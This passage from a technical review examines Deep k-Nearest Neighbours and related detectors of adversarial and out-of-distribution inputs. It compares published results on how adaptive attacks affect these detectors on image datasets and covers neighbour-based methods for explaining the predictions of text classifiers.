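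A credibility threshold below this error rate therefore cannot reject any input for which one label has a majority, even if that label is wrong. A strong attack on the network's output can produce such a majority by changing the input so that most of its neighbours at the later layers belong to the wrong class.

| Network | DkNN error rate on clean test images | Credibility threshold | Pass rate of PGD images |
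|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2% | 0.05 | 64.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.3% | 0.11 | 69.3% |
| SVHN | 9.6% | 0.08 | 94.6% |
| GTSRB | 7.0% | 0.04 | 85.0% |

The threshold is below the error rate on SVHN and GTSRB, where PGD images pass most often, and above it on MNIST and, narrowly, Fashion-MNIST. This match is only suggestive, because there are four networks and the error rates come from test images. The calibration examples for SVHN and GTSRB may also have been easier than the test images, in which case a bare majority might not always have been enough to pass.

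Raising the threshold above the error rate would remove the problem, but it would also reject more clean images.

### Attacks designed for DkNN

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence the model uses. Such attacks are an important test because, as Sitawarin and Wagner point out, attackers with full knowledge had already defeated many earlier detectors that looked for statistical irregularities in hidden layers.

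Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN themselves with an adaptive attack. They assumed the attacker knows the training data and targeted the network's internal representations instead of its output. The attack changed DkNN's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1.

The adaptive test understates the worst case, because an attacker who knew about DkNN could still have used BIM. BIM is not designed to attack DkNN, yet it left DkNN wrong on 83.2% of MNIST images at ε = 0.25 and 82.1% of SVHN images at ε = 0.05. The adaptive test caused fewer errors even though it allowed larger changes to each pixel.

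Dziedzic and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They used an attack of the same kind as the 2018 adaptive test, and DkNN accepted the following shares of the attacked images with a wrong label:

| Network | Attack on internal representations | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.8% | 63.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 34.2% | 57.9% |
| SVHN | 43.0% | 91.8% |
| GTSRB | 46.3% | 83.5% |

Sitawarin and Wagner designed a stronger adaptive attack and tested it on MNIST alongside their own version of the 2018 attack. They assumed the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including the training data, the network's weights, k and the calibration set. Some of their tests limited the change to each pixel, and others aimed for a similar Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

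| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN accuracy | Mean credibility of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 adaptive test | 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin-Wagner | 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| 2018 adaptive test | Euclidean distance of about 3.4 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| Sitawarin-Wagner | Euclidean distance of about 3.4 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

When they raised the per-pixel limit to 0.3, DkNN classified none of the images correctly.

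A credibility threshold of 0.1, which rejects about 8% of clean digits, accepted 28% of these adversarial examples at ε = 0.2 and 43% at ε = 0.3. All the images accepted at ε = 0.3 were misclassified, because accuracy was zero at that ε. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a more robust way to detect adversarial examples than softmax confidence, which is consistent with the later pass rates.

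They designed their attack to make small changes, not to produce high credibility, and they note that simple adjustments might raise the scores. The last row of the table already shows a mean credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean digits. Credibility also rises when the attacker is allowed to change the image more, because the image can then move closer to training examples of the wrong class.

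Later studies, including Sitawarin and Wagner's follow-up, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), found even stronger attacks. Li and colleagues reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 5.71% with less than half the average Euclidean distance that Sitawarin and Wagner had needed to reach 17.44%. At a distance of about 3.0, their adversarial examples had a mean credibility of 0.46. In one of their tests, a threshold of 0.5 caught 71.4% of the adversarial examples but also rejected 47.5% of clean images.

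Wang and colleagues show how much a robustness estimate can depend on the attack. They let each attack change a pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. When DkNN searched the third and fourth blocks of their CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was 54.9% under Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, 54.1% under Li and colleagues' attack and 41.0% under Wang and colleagues' own attack.

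DkNN still seemed to protect this network somewhat, since the network's own output was correct on 31.7% of images under PGD at the same limit. But the two figures come from different attacks, and a better attack on DkNN could narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues did not report credibility scores.

They also examined which images resist their attack. The 50 nearest neighbours had all agreed before the attack for 86.9% of the images on which it failed, but for only 22.9% of those on which it succeeded. Images with strong support in the training data are therefore harder to attack, which fits the idea behind DkNN, although some attacks on them still succeed.

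Keeping some details of DkNN secret may not help much. When DkNN searched only the fourth block, an attack on that block reduced its accuracy to 36.7%. An attacker who did not know this and targeted both the third and fourth blocks reduced it to 37.1%. Keeping the network itself secret appears to matter more. DkNN on LeNet5 kept an accuracy of at least 70% on adversarial examples that Li and colleagues made for one MNIST network.

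### Does a successful attack change what the image shows?

Papernot and McDaniel argue that not every success of their adaptive test should count against DkNN. In the altered images they show, the digit is ambiguous or has visibly turned into the one that DkNN predicts. If an image that started as a 7 now shows a 3, DkNN is not wrong to call it a 3. They explain that the digits change in this way because the test has to alter the first layer's representation, which encodes basic shapes, to find neighbours of the wrong class there.

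They also question the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same prediction for every image within ε of the original. If some of those images look ambiguous to people, the requirement is too strict. Malicious software allows a more objective check, because researchers can run the altered program and see whether it still does harm.

Dziedzic and colleagues also report that their attack on internal representations usually made the wrong digit appear in the background, clearly visible in most cases. Sitawarin and Wagner found that attacks limited by Euclidean distance often changed the image in a meaningful way. Some 4s had closed tops and could pass for 9s, and one 6 had lost part of the stroke that distinguishes it from a 5.

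The argument is much weaker for attacks with a per-pixel limit. Sitawarin and Wagner found that these attacks usually spread small changes over the whole image without noticeably altering its meaning. Yet such an attack reduced accuracy to 17.44% at ε = 0.2. MNIST digits are white on black, so even at ε = 0.3 an attacker can add only dark grey strokes to the background and cannot darken a white stroke by more than 30%. The original digit should usually remain brighter than any added strokes.

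Sitawarin and Wagner's attacks also contradict Papernot and McDaniel's explanation, because they show that an attacker does not need to change the basic shapes that the first layer encodes. The neighbours at the first layer generally kept the true label, but the later layers outvoted them, so DkNN still predicted the wrong label.

The papers' claims about what the altered images show are based on a few printed examples. None of the papers reports asking people to label the images without seeing the originals, which would show how many of DkNN's apparent errors are reasonable answers. Such a test would probably show that some of the errors under Euclidean limits are reasonable, but far fewer of those under per-pixel limits.

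## Do other ways of scoring the neighbours work better?

Scores that use the distances to the neighbours can reject inputs that DkNN accepts only because their neighbours share a label. In a synthetic test, two such scores do this almost perfectly. On real images, the improvement over DkNN varies by network. The distance score that has become a standard baseline uses a single layer.

### A test with three clusters

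Dziedzic and colleagues compared DkNN with four other methods on points in a plane. They drew 1,000 training points from each of three round clusters, with centres at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7) and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A small network with one hidden layer classified 98.8% of points correctly. The researchers then set each method's threshold to accept 96.5% of new points from the same clusters and gave it three other kinds of points:

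- Distant points lie around (23, 3), ten units from the nearest cluster centre.
- Midway points lie tightly around (8, 3), which is exactly five units from all three centres.
- Overlap points lie around (4, 5), halfway between two of the centres. Dziedzic and colleagues consider a pass rate of 50% ideal for them, because about half fall where the class is uncertain.

The methods include p-DkNN, which is Dziedzic and colleagues' own successor to DkNN, and the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). Dziedzic and colleagues call Raghuram and colleagues' detector ReBeL.

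| Method | Distant points accepted | Midway points accepted | Overlap points accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| DkNN | 100% | 99.9% | 75.1% |
| ReBeL | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Trust score | 4.0% | 0.5% | 53.3% |
| p-DkNN | 0% | 0% | 49.8% |

DkNN accepts every distant point because the point's neighbours all come from the cluster at (13, 3), so their labels agree, and DkNN does not use their distance. It also accepts nearly all the midway points, perhaps because the network's layers move each of them closer to one class than to the others.

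Both methods that reject distant and midway points include distances in their scores. ReBeL tests the neighbours' labels more carefully than DkNN does, but it still accepts most of these points.

A similar failure seems to occur with real images. While developing p-DkNN, Dziedzic and colleagues tried a version that considered a class only if it supplied at least a tenth of the neighbours at every layer. This version accepted 56% of notMNIST letters with a p-value of 0, apparently because only one digit class was left to consider.

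### How p-DkNN works

The full p-DkNN procedure finds neighbours among validation examples, which the network has not trained on, and compares their distances class by class:

1. At each layer, it finds the k validation examples closest to the input by Euclidean distance and groups their distances by class.
2. An analysis of variance tests whether the average distance is the same for every class present. If the result is not significant, the layer provides no clear evidence for any class, and the procedure uses this p-value for all pairs of classes.
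3. Otherwise, t-tests compare the classes two at a time. Each gives a p-value for the claim that one class is closer to the input than the other, and an effect size, which is the difference between their average distances divided by the spread.
4. Running many tests makes it likelier that some are significant by chance, so the procedure corrects the p-values for this.
5. It averages the p-values for each pair of classes over the layers and doubles the result. It then averages over the competing classes and doubles again, which leaves one p-value per class.
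6. If no class has a p-value below the chosen level, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the class with the largest average effect size.
7. It still abstains if the input lies too far outside the predicted class's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the stored examples of the class.

The doubling in step 5 is necessary because the layers' p-values are not independent. Suppose one p-value, p₁, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let a second one equal 0.1 − p₁ whenever p₁ is below 0.1, and p₁ otherwise. Each is a valid p-value on its own, but their average is exactly 0.05 whenever p₁ is below 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. A valid p-value may be at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. Dziedzic and colleagues rely on a result by Vovk and Wang that doubling the average is enough for any kind of dependence.

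Doubling also makes the procedure very cautious. With four equally weighted layers, a p-value of 0.1 at one layer raises the doubled average to 0.05, even if the other three p-values are 0. One inconclusive layer can therefore make the procedure abstain.

### What its p-values test

DkNN and p-DkNN use p-values in opposite ways. DkNN's null hypothesis is that the input is an ordinary example of a label, so a small p-value counts against that label. p-DkNN compares classes in pairs. Its null hypothesis is that the second class is no closer to the input than the first, so a small p-value counts in favour of the second class.

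Dziedzic and colleagues designed the procedure this way to limit how often it accepts out-of-distribution inputs. But the t-tests only compare how close the classes are, and an out-of-distribution input can easily be closer to one class than to the rest.

Suppose an input's neighbours from class A are at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and those from class B are at 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. The t-test gives a p-value below 0.001 for the claim that A is closer. Adding ten units to every distance would leave the p-value unchanged, because the difference between the averages and the spread within each class would stay the same. The p-value therefore doesn't measure how far the neighbours are from the input.

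The cluster experiment confirms this. All the distant points passed the t-tests, and only the convex hull check rejected them. For the midway points, 53% of the rejections came from inconclusive p-values and 47% from the convex hull check.

The network classifies about 99% of clean MNIST images correctly, but Dziedzic and colleagues report that a strict version of p-DkNN can also reject 10% of these clean images. Unlike DkNN's conformal p-values, the tests in p-DkNN set no limit on the rate of false alarms, so users have to measure it on clean data.

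### Gains and losses on real images

Dziedzic and colleagues simplified p-DkNN for their main comparison with DkNN so that it would reject fewer clean images. They searched the training data for neighbours and left out the analysis of variance, the correction for multiple tests and the convex hull check that had rejected all the distant points.

They also set the acceptance level for each network to match the other methods' pass rates on clean inputs. The levels range from 0.0019 on MNIST to 0.15 on SVHN, so these levels work as tuned thresholds, not as error rates chosen in advance.

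The next table is calculated from the pass rates and accuracies in this comparison, which also supplied the DkNN results in the previous two sections. Each entry is the share of inputs that p-DkNN accepted with a wrong label minus the same share for DkNN, in percentage points, so a negative number means p-DkNN made fewer of these errors. Any accepted image from a foreign dataset counts as wrong.

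| Inputs | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST (first two networks) or CIFAR-10 (last two) | −5.3 | −0.9 | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Second foreign dataset | −13.0 | −28.0 | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| Rotated images | −2.5 | +7.0 | +7.0 | −6.4 |
| FGSM | −10.3 | +8.4 | +2.0 | −2.7 |
| PGD | −12.7 | −6.1 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Attack on internal representations | +2.1 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −7.6 |

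The simplified p-DkNN made fewer of these errors than DkNN in 17 of the 24 cases. It improved most clearly on MNIST, but did worse on SVHN for every kind of input except the PGD images and those from the attack on internal representations. On GTSRB, its acceptance rate for clean images was 1.2 points lower than DkNN's, which could account for some of its small gains there.

The average improvement on images from foreign datasets was 5.3 points, but most of this came from one case, MNIST digits given to the Fashion-MNIST network. Without it, the average would be 2.0 points. The simplified p-DkNN still accepted between 16% and 41% of the images from each foreign dataset.

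A lower pass rate can reflect fewer correct predictions rather than fewer wrong ones. When the attack targeted the MNIST network's internal representations, p-DkNN accepted 16.1% of the images and DkNN accepted 44.2%. But DkNN classified 73% of its accepted images correctly, compared with 13% for p-DkNN, so p-DkNN accepted slightly more wrong predictions overall.

### Testing the class counts at each layer

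Raghuram and colleagues, in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, keep the neighbours' labels but compare them with what is normal for each layer and class. Their method learns how often neighbours of each class occur at a given layer for clean inputs that the network assigns to class c. If πᵢ is the usual share of class i, and kᵢ of an input's k neighbours belong to that class, the layer's score is

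T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ))

A higher score means the class counts differ more from the usual ones. Suppose images classified as a 4 usually have 80% of their neighbours labelled 4, 18% labelled 9 and 2% labelled 7. An image with eight 4s and two 9s among its ten neighbours has a score of 0.2, but one with eight 4s and two 7s has a score of 4.6. DkNN would treat the two images alike because each has two disagreeing neighbours. Raghuram and colleagues note that DkNN's count corresponds to a special case of their test with only two categories, the predicted class and everything else.

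The method converts each layer's score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of clean inputs. It can do the same for pairs of layers. Fisher's method then combines the p-values by adding their logarithms. A low combined p-value for the predicted class indicates that the input may be out-of-distribution.

For adversarial examples, the method also tests how well the input fits the other classes. An altered 7 that the network classifies as a 3 should look unusual for a 3 but fairly normal for a 7. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest combined p-value among the other classes to the combined p-value for the predicted class. Using this ratio instead of the predicted class alone improved detection in every combination tested.

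Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but each layer's output depends on the layer before it. Dziedzic and colleagues criticise the method for this assumption. In the extreme case of four layers with identical p-values, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of about 14%.

The assumption does little harm to detection, because Raghuram and colleagues choose the final threshold from the scores of clean inputs, which keeps the false-alarm rate near the target even if the layers are dependent. They also tried the harmonic mean of the p-values, which is designed for dependent tests, and a method that models all the layers jointly. The table shows average precision, which is 100% when every attacked image scores higher than every clean one.

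| Way of combining the layers | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 73.9% | 96.3% | 77.3% | 96.7% |
| Fisher's method, with pairs of layers | 73.8% | 96.3% | 77.1% | 96.6% |
| Harmonic mean | 72.5% | 95.9% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| All layers jointly | 71.6% | 95.6% | 74.4% | 96.5% |

Fisher's method did best throughout, though often by a small margin, and adding pairs of layers did not help. Raghuram and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that the joint method needs more examples per class than they had.

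Their method detected adversarial examples better than DkNN and the other methods tested in most of the experiments. When Dziedzic and colleagues repeated the comparison with PGD images, p-DkNN did best on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it did about as well as Raghuram and colleagues' method, but two detectors that Dziedzic and colleagues describe as supervised did clearly better.

### The trust score

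The trust score compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Jiang and colleagues measure the distance from the input to each class as the distance to that class's closest training example, after optionally removing examples in sparse regions as likely outliers. A score below 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the one the classifier chose.

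In the earlier fruit example, the oranges are at (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 5), and the lemons are at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). A new fruit at (5, 4) is 1.0 from the nearest orange and 4.2 from the nearest lemon, so the label "orange" gets a trust score of 4.2. The strange fruit at (40, 30) is 42.2 from the nearest orange and 47.8 from the nearest lemon. Its three nearest neighbours are all oranges, but its trust score is only 1.1. As an input moves away from all the training data, the ratio approaches 1. This helps explain why the trust score rejects almost all the distant and midway points in the cluster test.

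Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-separated classes, a high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier and a low score means it does not. But even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. The result covers only the choice between known classes, so it does not ensure a low score for an image that belongs to none of them.

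Jiang and colleagues mainly tested how well the score finds misclassified inputs. It consistently outperformed the classifiers' own confidence on five datasets with relatively few input variables. It brought little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. In another experiment, the score's advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

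The trust score also did worse than DkNN at detecting foreign images in Dziedzic and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison. A method can therefore reject nearly every strange point in two dimensions and still do badly on image representations with hundreds of dimensions. The cluster test reveals a weakness in DkNN, but it is a poor predictor of which method will do better in practice.

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines an input's similarities to the nearest examples of every class with the network's output probabilities to compute a single trust score.

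### Distance at one late layer

A simpler detector ignores the labels and measures only how far an input is from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) takes the representation from the layer before the class scores and scales it to length one. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest training example, and an input counts as out-of-distribution if that distance exceeds a threshold.

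Because of this scaling, the method finds the same neighbours at that layer as DkNN's cosine search would, and differs only in how it uses them. Sun and colleagues say that scaling matters a great deal, and found that simply using distances from a standard classifier's representation did not work well.

The method was tested on a residual network for CIFAR-10, using k = 50 and five foreign datasets. The test measured the share of foreign images that passed thresholds set to accept 95% of clean images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the data in each direction. The energy score combines all the class scores instead of using only the largest probability.

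| Score | Mean pass rate | Lowest and highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 45.2% and 66.5% |
| Energy | 38.0% | 10.2% and 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 6.0% and 83.5% |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 29.2% | 18.5% and 47.8% |

The neighbour distance beat softmax confidence on all five datasets. Mahalanobis distance did better than the neighbour distance on three of them but failed badly on the other two.

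Contrastive training helped even more. It pulls images of the same class together in the representation and pushes other images apart, and it lowered the mean pass rate for the neighbour distance to 11.1%. But 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images still passed, because they resemble CIFAR-10 images more closely. The comparison does not include DkNN, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from using distances instead of labels.

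Later benchmarks separate easy and hard cases. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near datasets differ from the training data only in what the images show, while far datasets also differ clearly in style. The updated version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), gives these AUROC values for networks with ordinary training:

| Training data | Foreign data | Softmax confidence | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 90.6% |
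| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2% | 90.2% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, neighbour distance is better than softmax confidence at detecting images in a different style, but worse at detecting unfamiliar objects in a familiar style. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a new object may lie close to training images of a similar object.

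*OODD* (2025) lists the same AUROC values for neighbour distance on ImageNet, so they probably come from the earlier benchmark. It also reports that, with 1,000 classes and a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, neighbour distance accepts 70.9% of near images and 34.1% of far ones, while the energy score accepts 68.6% and 38.4%.

In 2026, researchers still use neighbour distance as a standard baseline for new detectors, but define it differently. *Catalyst* (2026) averages the distances to all k neighbours instead of using only the k-th, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses cosine distance. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) places neighbour distance at one end of a range of detectors because it assumes very little about the overall shape of the training data. However, the method must compare each input with stored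 examples, which can take a lot of computation for large datasets, according to *ReMaD* (2026).

### Does it help to use every layer?

DkNN searches every layer on the assumption that earlier layers contain evidence that the last layers have lost. The best support for this assumption comes from Raghuram and colleagues, who ran their detector on different sets of layers. The table again gives average precision on attacked images. "All layers" includes the raw pixels.

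| Layers tested | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 63.5% | 91.4% | 74.0% | 96.6% |
| Last two | 64.4% | 92.1% | 74.1% | 96.9% |
| Last three | 68.5% | 93.9% | 74.7% | 96.6% |
| All | 73.8% | 96.3% | 77.1% | 96.6% |

Using all layers instead of the last three improved average precision by 5.3 points for PGD on SVHN and by about 2.4 points in two other cases. It made no difference for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. Raghuram and colleagues point out that this attack is designed around the class scores, which are the output of the last layer.

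The attacks were also very weak. PGD could change each pixel by only 1/255 of its range, and the Carlini-Wagner images barely crossed into the wrong class. Early layers should be most useful against such small changes.

Raghuram and colleagues' detector compares each layer with what is normal for that layer, whereas DkNN pools the votes, so extra layers could help the detector without helping DkNN. When Wang and colleagues attacked DkNN on CIFAR-10, adding the first two blocks of layers barely changed its accuracy.

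The weights that Dziedzic and colleagues chose for p-DkNN are evidence against treating all layers equally. In the main comparison, they gave the last layer 94% of the weight on MNIST (and the other three layers 2% each), 81% on SVHN, and 70% on Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB. They justify this by pointing out that the classes are still mixed together in every layer except the last. For larger networks, such as the 34-layer one for CIFAR-10, they recommend giving more weight to several of the final layers.

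Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between computing the trust score from the last layer and from the one before it, but they did not combine layers. Sun and colleagues' detector beat softmax confidence on many foreign datasets using only one late layer, though adding earlier layers might still help.

Some recent detectors use selected layers. *MM++* (2026) joins the representation before the class scores to a few chosen intermediate ones, scales them to length one and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. A "multi-scale" Mahalanobis detector wins, according to the title of *Don't Collapse Your Features*. These methods measure distances to class centres, so the extra layers might help them without helping DkNN's vote.

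For out-of-distribution inputs, the direct test would compare DkNN using one, several and all layers of the same network, with the clean pass rate held fixed. Neither Raghuram and colleagues nor Dziedzic and colleagues report such a test.

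## What happens when the method is applied to text models?

DkNN classifies text about as accurately as the network it is applied to, as it does with images. There is no comparable record of how well its credibility score works on unusual or altered text. The first researchers to apply DkNN to text used the nearest neighbours to explain the network's predictions. Later methods for text models drop either the search over every layer or the conformal calibration.

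### Turning a sentence into one vector

A neighbour search can only compare vectors with the same number of entries. An image network usually meets this requirement because it receives pictures of one size, so each layer outputs the same number of values for every picture. A text network receives sentences of different lengths. It first turns each word into a vector, and many of its layers then output one vector per word, so they produce more values for a twenty-word sentence than for an eight-word one.

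Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, get a fixed-size representation of a sentence in two ways. Their LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, update a state vector after each word, and DkNN uses the final state as the layer's representation. Their convolutional networks (CNNs) apply filters to groups of three, four or five consecutive words, and max pooling keeps only each filter's largest value in the sentence. If two filters output (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) at three positions, the pooled vector is (0.7, 0.9), and it would still have two entries if the sentence had thirty words.

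With k = 75, DkNN collects 375 neighbours from the five layers of the LSTM network and 300 from four layers of the CNN. Wallace and colleagues replaced the original method's approximate search with a k-d tree, which divides the stored vectors into nested regions and skips those too far away to contain a neighbour. The tree search is slower but finds the exact nearest neighbours.

The experiments cover six text tasks. In five, the input is a single text: film reviews (SST), customer reviews (CR), questions sorted by topic (TREC), opinions (MPQA), and subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ). In the sixth, SNLI, the network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, DkNN searches only the two layers after the network combines the sentences, so it compares whole pairs.

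| Task | LSTM, softmax | LSTM, DkNN | CNN, softmax | CNN, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 86.7% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| CR | 82.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| TREC | 91.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| MPQA | 88.9% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| SUBJ | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| SNLI | 81.2% | 81.0% | – | – |

DkNN loses at most 0.4 points and sometimes gains 0.1. Wallace and colleagues describe the stored labels as the network's own predictions for the training examples, whereas DkNN normally stores the true labels. If their program did store predictions, an agreeing neighbour shows only that the network predicted the same label for a similar training example, and that label may be wrong.

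### Explaining a prediction by leaving out words

A common way to explain a text classifier's prediction is to remove one word at a time and measure how far the softmax confidence falls. Wallace and colleagues measure the fall in conformity instead, which is the share of neighbours, over all layers, that have the predicted label. If c(x, y) is the conformity of input x with label y, the importance of a word w is

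importance(w) = c(x, y) − c(x without w, y)

Suppose that an LSTM network classifies "a charming little film" as positive, and 330 of its 375 neighbours are positive. Its conformity is 0.88. Removing each word in turn might give these results:

| Word removed | Positive neighbours | Conformity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 330 | 0.88 | 0 |
| charming | 120 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| little | 315 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
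| film | 330 | 0.88 | 0 |

Dividing by the total, 0.60, gives "charming" 93% of the importance and "little" 7%. A word has negative importance if removing it raises the conformity, because the word was evidence against the prediction.

On SST, Wallace and colleagues compared this method with the fall in softmax confidence and with a gradient method, which estimates the effect of removing a word from the slope of the network's output. They counted a word as highlighted if it had at least about 5% of the total importance. The average sentence had 20.23 words. On average, conformity highlighted 3.65 of them, softmax confidence 5.79 and the gradient 5.32.

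A shorter list of highlighted words is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Conformity can change only in steps of 1/375, so removing a minor word often leaves it unchanged, while softmax confidence nearly always changes slightly. Wallace and colleagues judged whether the right words were highlighted mainly by looking at examples, where the conformity method did not highlight words such as "fiction" and "clash" that the other methods did.

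They also ran a more controlled test with the word "terribly", which is negative alone but positive in "terribly charismatic". They took positive sentences containing "great" and replaced that word with "terribly" followed by "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive". This gave 66 examples, and they used each method to rank the words in them from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 for the gradient and 1.68 for softmax confidence, so both usually placed it at or near the most negative position. Its average rank for conformity was 7.9. The test clearly supports conformity, but it covers only one word in one kind of phrase.

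The method fails on redundant sentences. If a review praises a film in four different ways, removing any one of them leaves the other three, and the neighbours barely change. No word then gets much importance, although the praise as a whole decides the prediction. Wallace and colleagues say their method has higher precision and slightly lower recall than confidence-based methods.

### Finding shortcuts in a dataset

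SNLI contains annotation artefacts, which are accidental patterns left by the people who wrote the examples. Many contradictions, for instance, contain a negation or a verb such as "sleeping". A network can learn to predict the label from these words without comparing the two sentences.

Wallace and colleagues took the five best-known artefact words for each class and ranked each word by importance among all the words in the hypotheses that contain it, with rank 1 the most important. The table averages their results over the five words of each class.

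| Class | Average rank by conformity | Average rank by softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Neutral | 1.73 | 3.37 |
| Contradiction | 1.70 | 3.29 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than softmax confidence did. Both always ranked the remaining word, "nobody", first. Measuring word importance with conformity can also expose an error. In one example, the network wrongly predicted that a premise about a man in a blue shirt entails "a man is wearing a black shirt", and conformity gave high importance to "wearing" rather than to the colour.

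The ranks agree with a list that other researchers compiled from the dataset, but this is only indirect evidence that the network relies on those words. A stronger test would be to plant an artificial shortcut in the training data and check whether each method detects it.

### Conformity is not credibility

Conformity is based on the same count as DkNN's nonconformity score, the number of neighbours that disagree with the label. If there are N neighbours in total and α of them disagree, conformity is 1 − α/N. Unlike DkNN's credibility score, conformity is not computed by comparison with a calibration set, so setting a threshold on it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

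Wallace and colleagues also tried calibrating the score as Papernot and McDaniel do, but found that this did not improve the explanations. This is unsurprising, because calibration keeps the order of scores for the same label and can only change the gaps between words' scores or create ties.

They recommend conformity for noisy and adversarial inputs, arguing that it is hard to change the neighbours at every layer. They support this with results on images and do not measure how well conformity detects foreign or altered text. Later attacks on DkNN's image classifiers weaken the argument, because an attacker can win the vote without changing the neighbours at the first layer.

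### Deep weighted averaging classifiers

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) computes conformal credibility for text and image models, but it changes the network to do so. Its classifier, DWAC, replaces the softmax during training, whereas DkNN replaces it only after training.

DWAC represents each input as a vector h in the final layer. For text, a convolutional network with attention produces this vector from a weighted sum over the word positions, which solves the length problem. Each training example i then gets a weight that falls quickly with its distance from the input:

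wᵢ = exp(−|h − hᵢ|²)

The probability of a class is the total weight of its training examples divided by the total weight of all training examples. During training, the network learns to place examples of the same class close together. Computing all the distances at every step would be too slow, so each step uses only the distances between examples in the current batch.

Card and colleagues use the negative of the class's total weight as the nonconformity score, without dividing it by the total for all classes. Suppose only three training examples matter, two of class A at a squared distance of 0.2 from the input and one of class B at 3. Their weights are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.05, so A has a probability of 97% and a total weight of 1.64. If each squared distance were 8 larger, A's probability would still be 97%, but its total weight would be 0.0005. An input at these larger distances would probably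 have very low credibility when compared with the calibration examples. DkNN's vote would be two to one in both cases.

Accuracy on the four text datasets is nearly the same as with a softmax. The last two columns give the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, DWAC | Gap, softmax | Gap, DWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 94.8% | 94.6% | 0.020 | 0.023 |
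| Stack Overflow question titles | 86.9% | 86.6% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.5% | 90.4% | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.0% | 73.8% | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The weights also show how much support a prediction has. For a Stack Overflow title about a menu in Drupal, a system for building websites, the three closest training titles are all about Drupal and each have a weight of 0.994. For "save data from editable division", a title in the Ajax category, the closest titles have weights of 0.214, 0.133 and 0.130 and come from three other categories.

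Card and colleagues tested credibility on out-of-distribution inputs, but only with images and tables of data. In the clearest case, they trained networks on six of the seven forest types in a dataset and tested them on the seventh. The mean credibility was 0.9 with the softmax network and 0.2 with DWAC. Ordinary inputs should average about 0.5, so the softmax network gave the unknown forest type higher credibility than most examples of the known types would get. DWAC also gave handwritten digits lower credibility than softmax did when both were trained on images of clothing, but the two methods gave similar scores when trained on one set of small photographs and tested on another.

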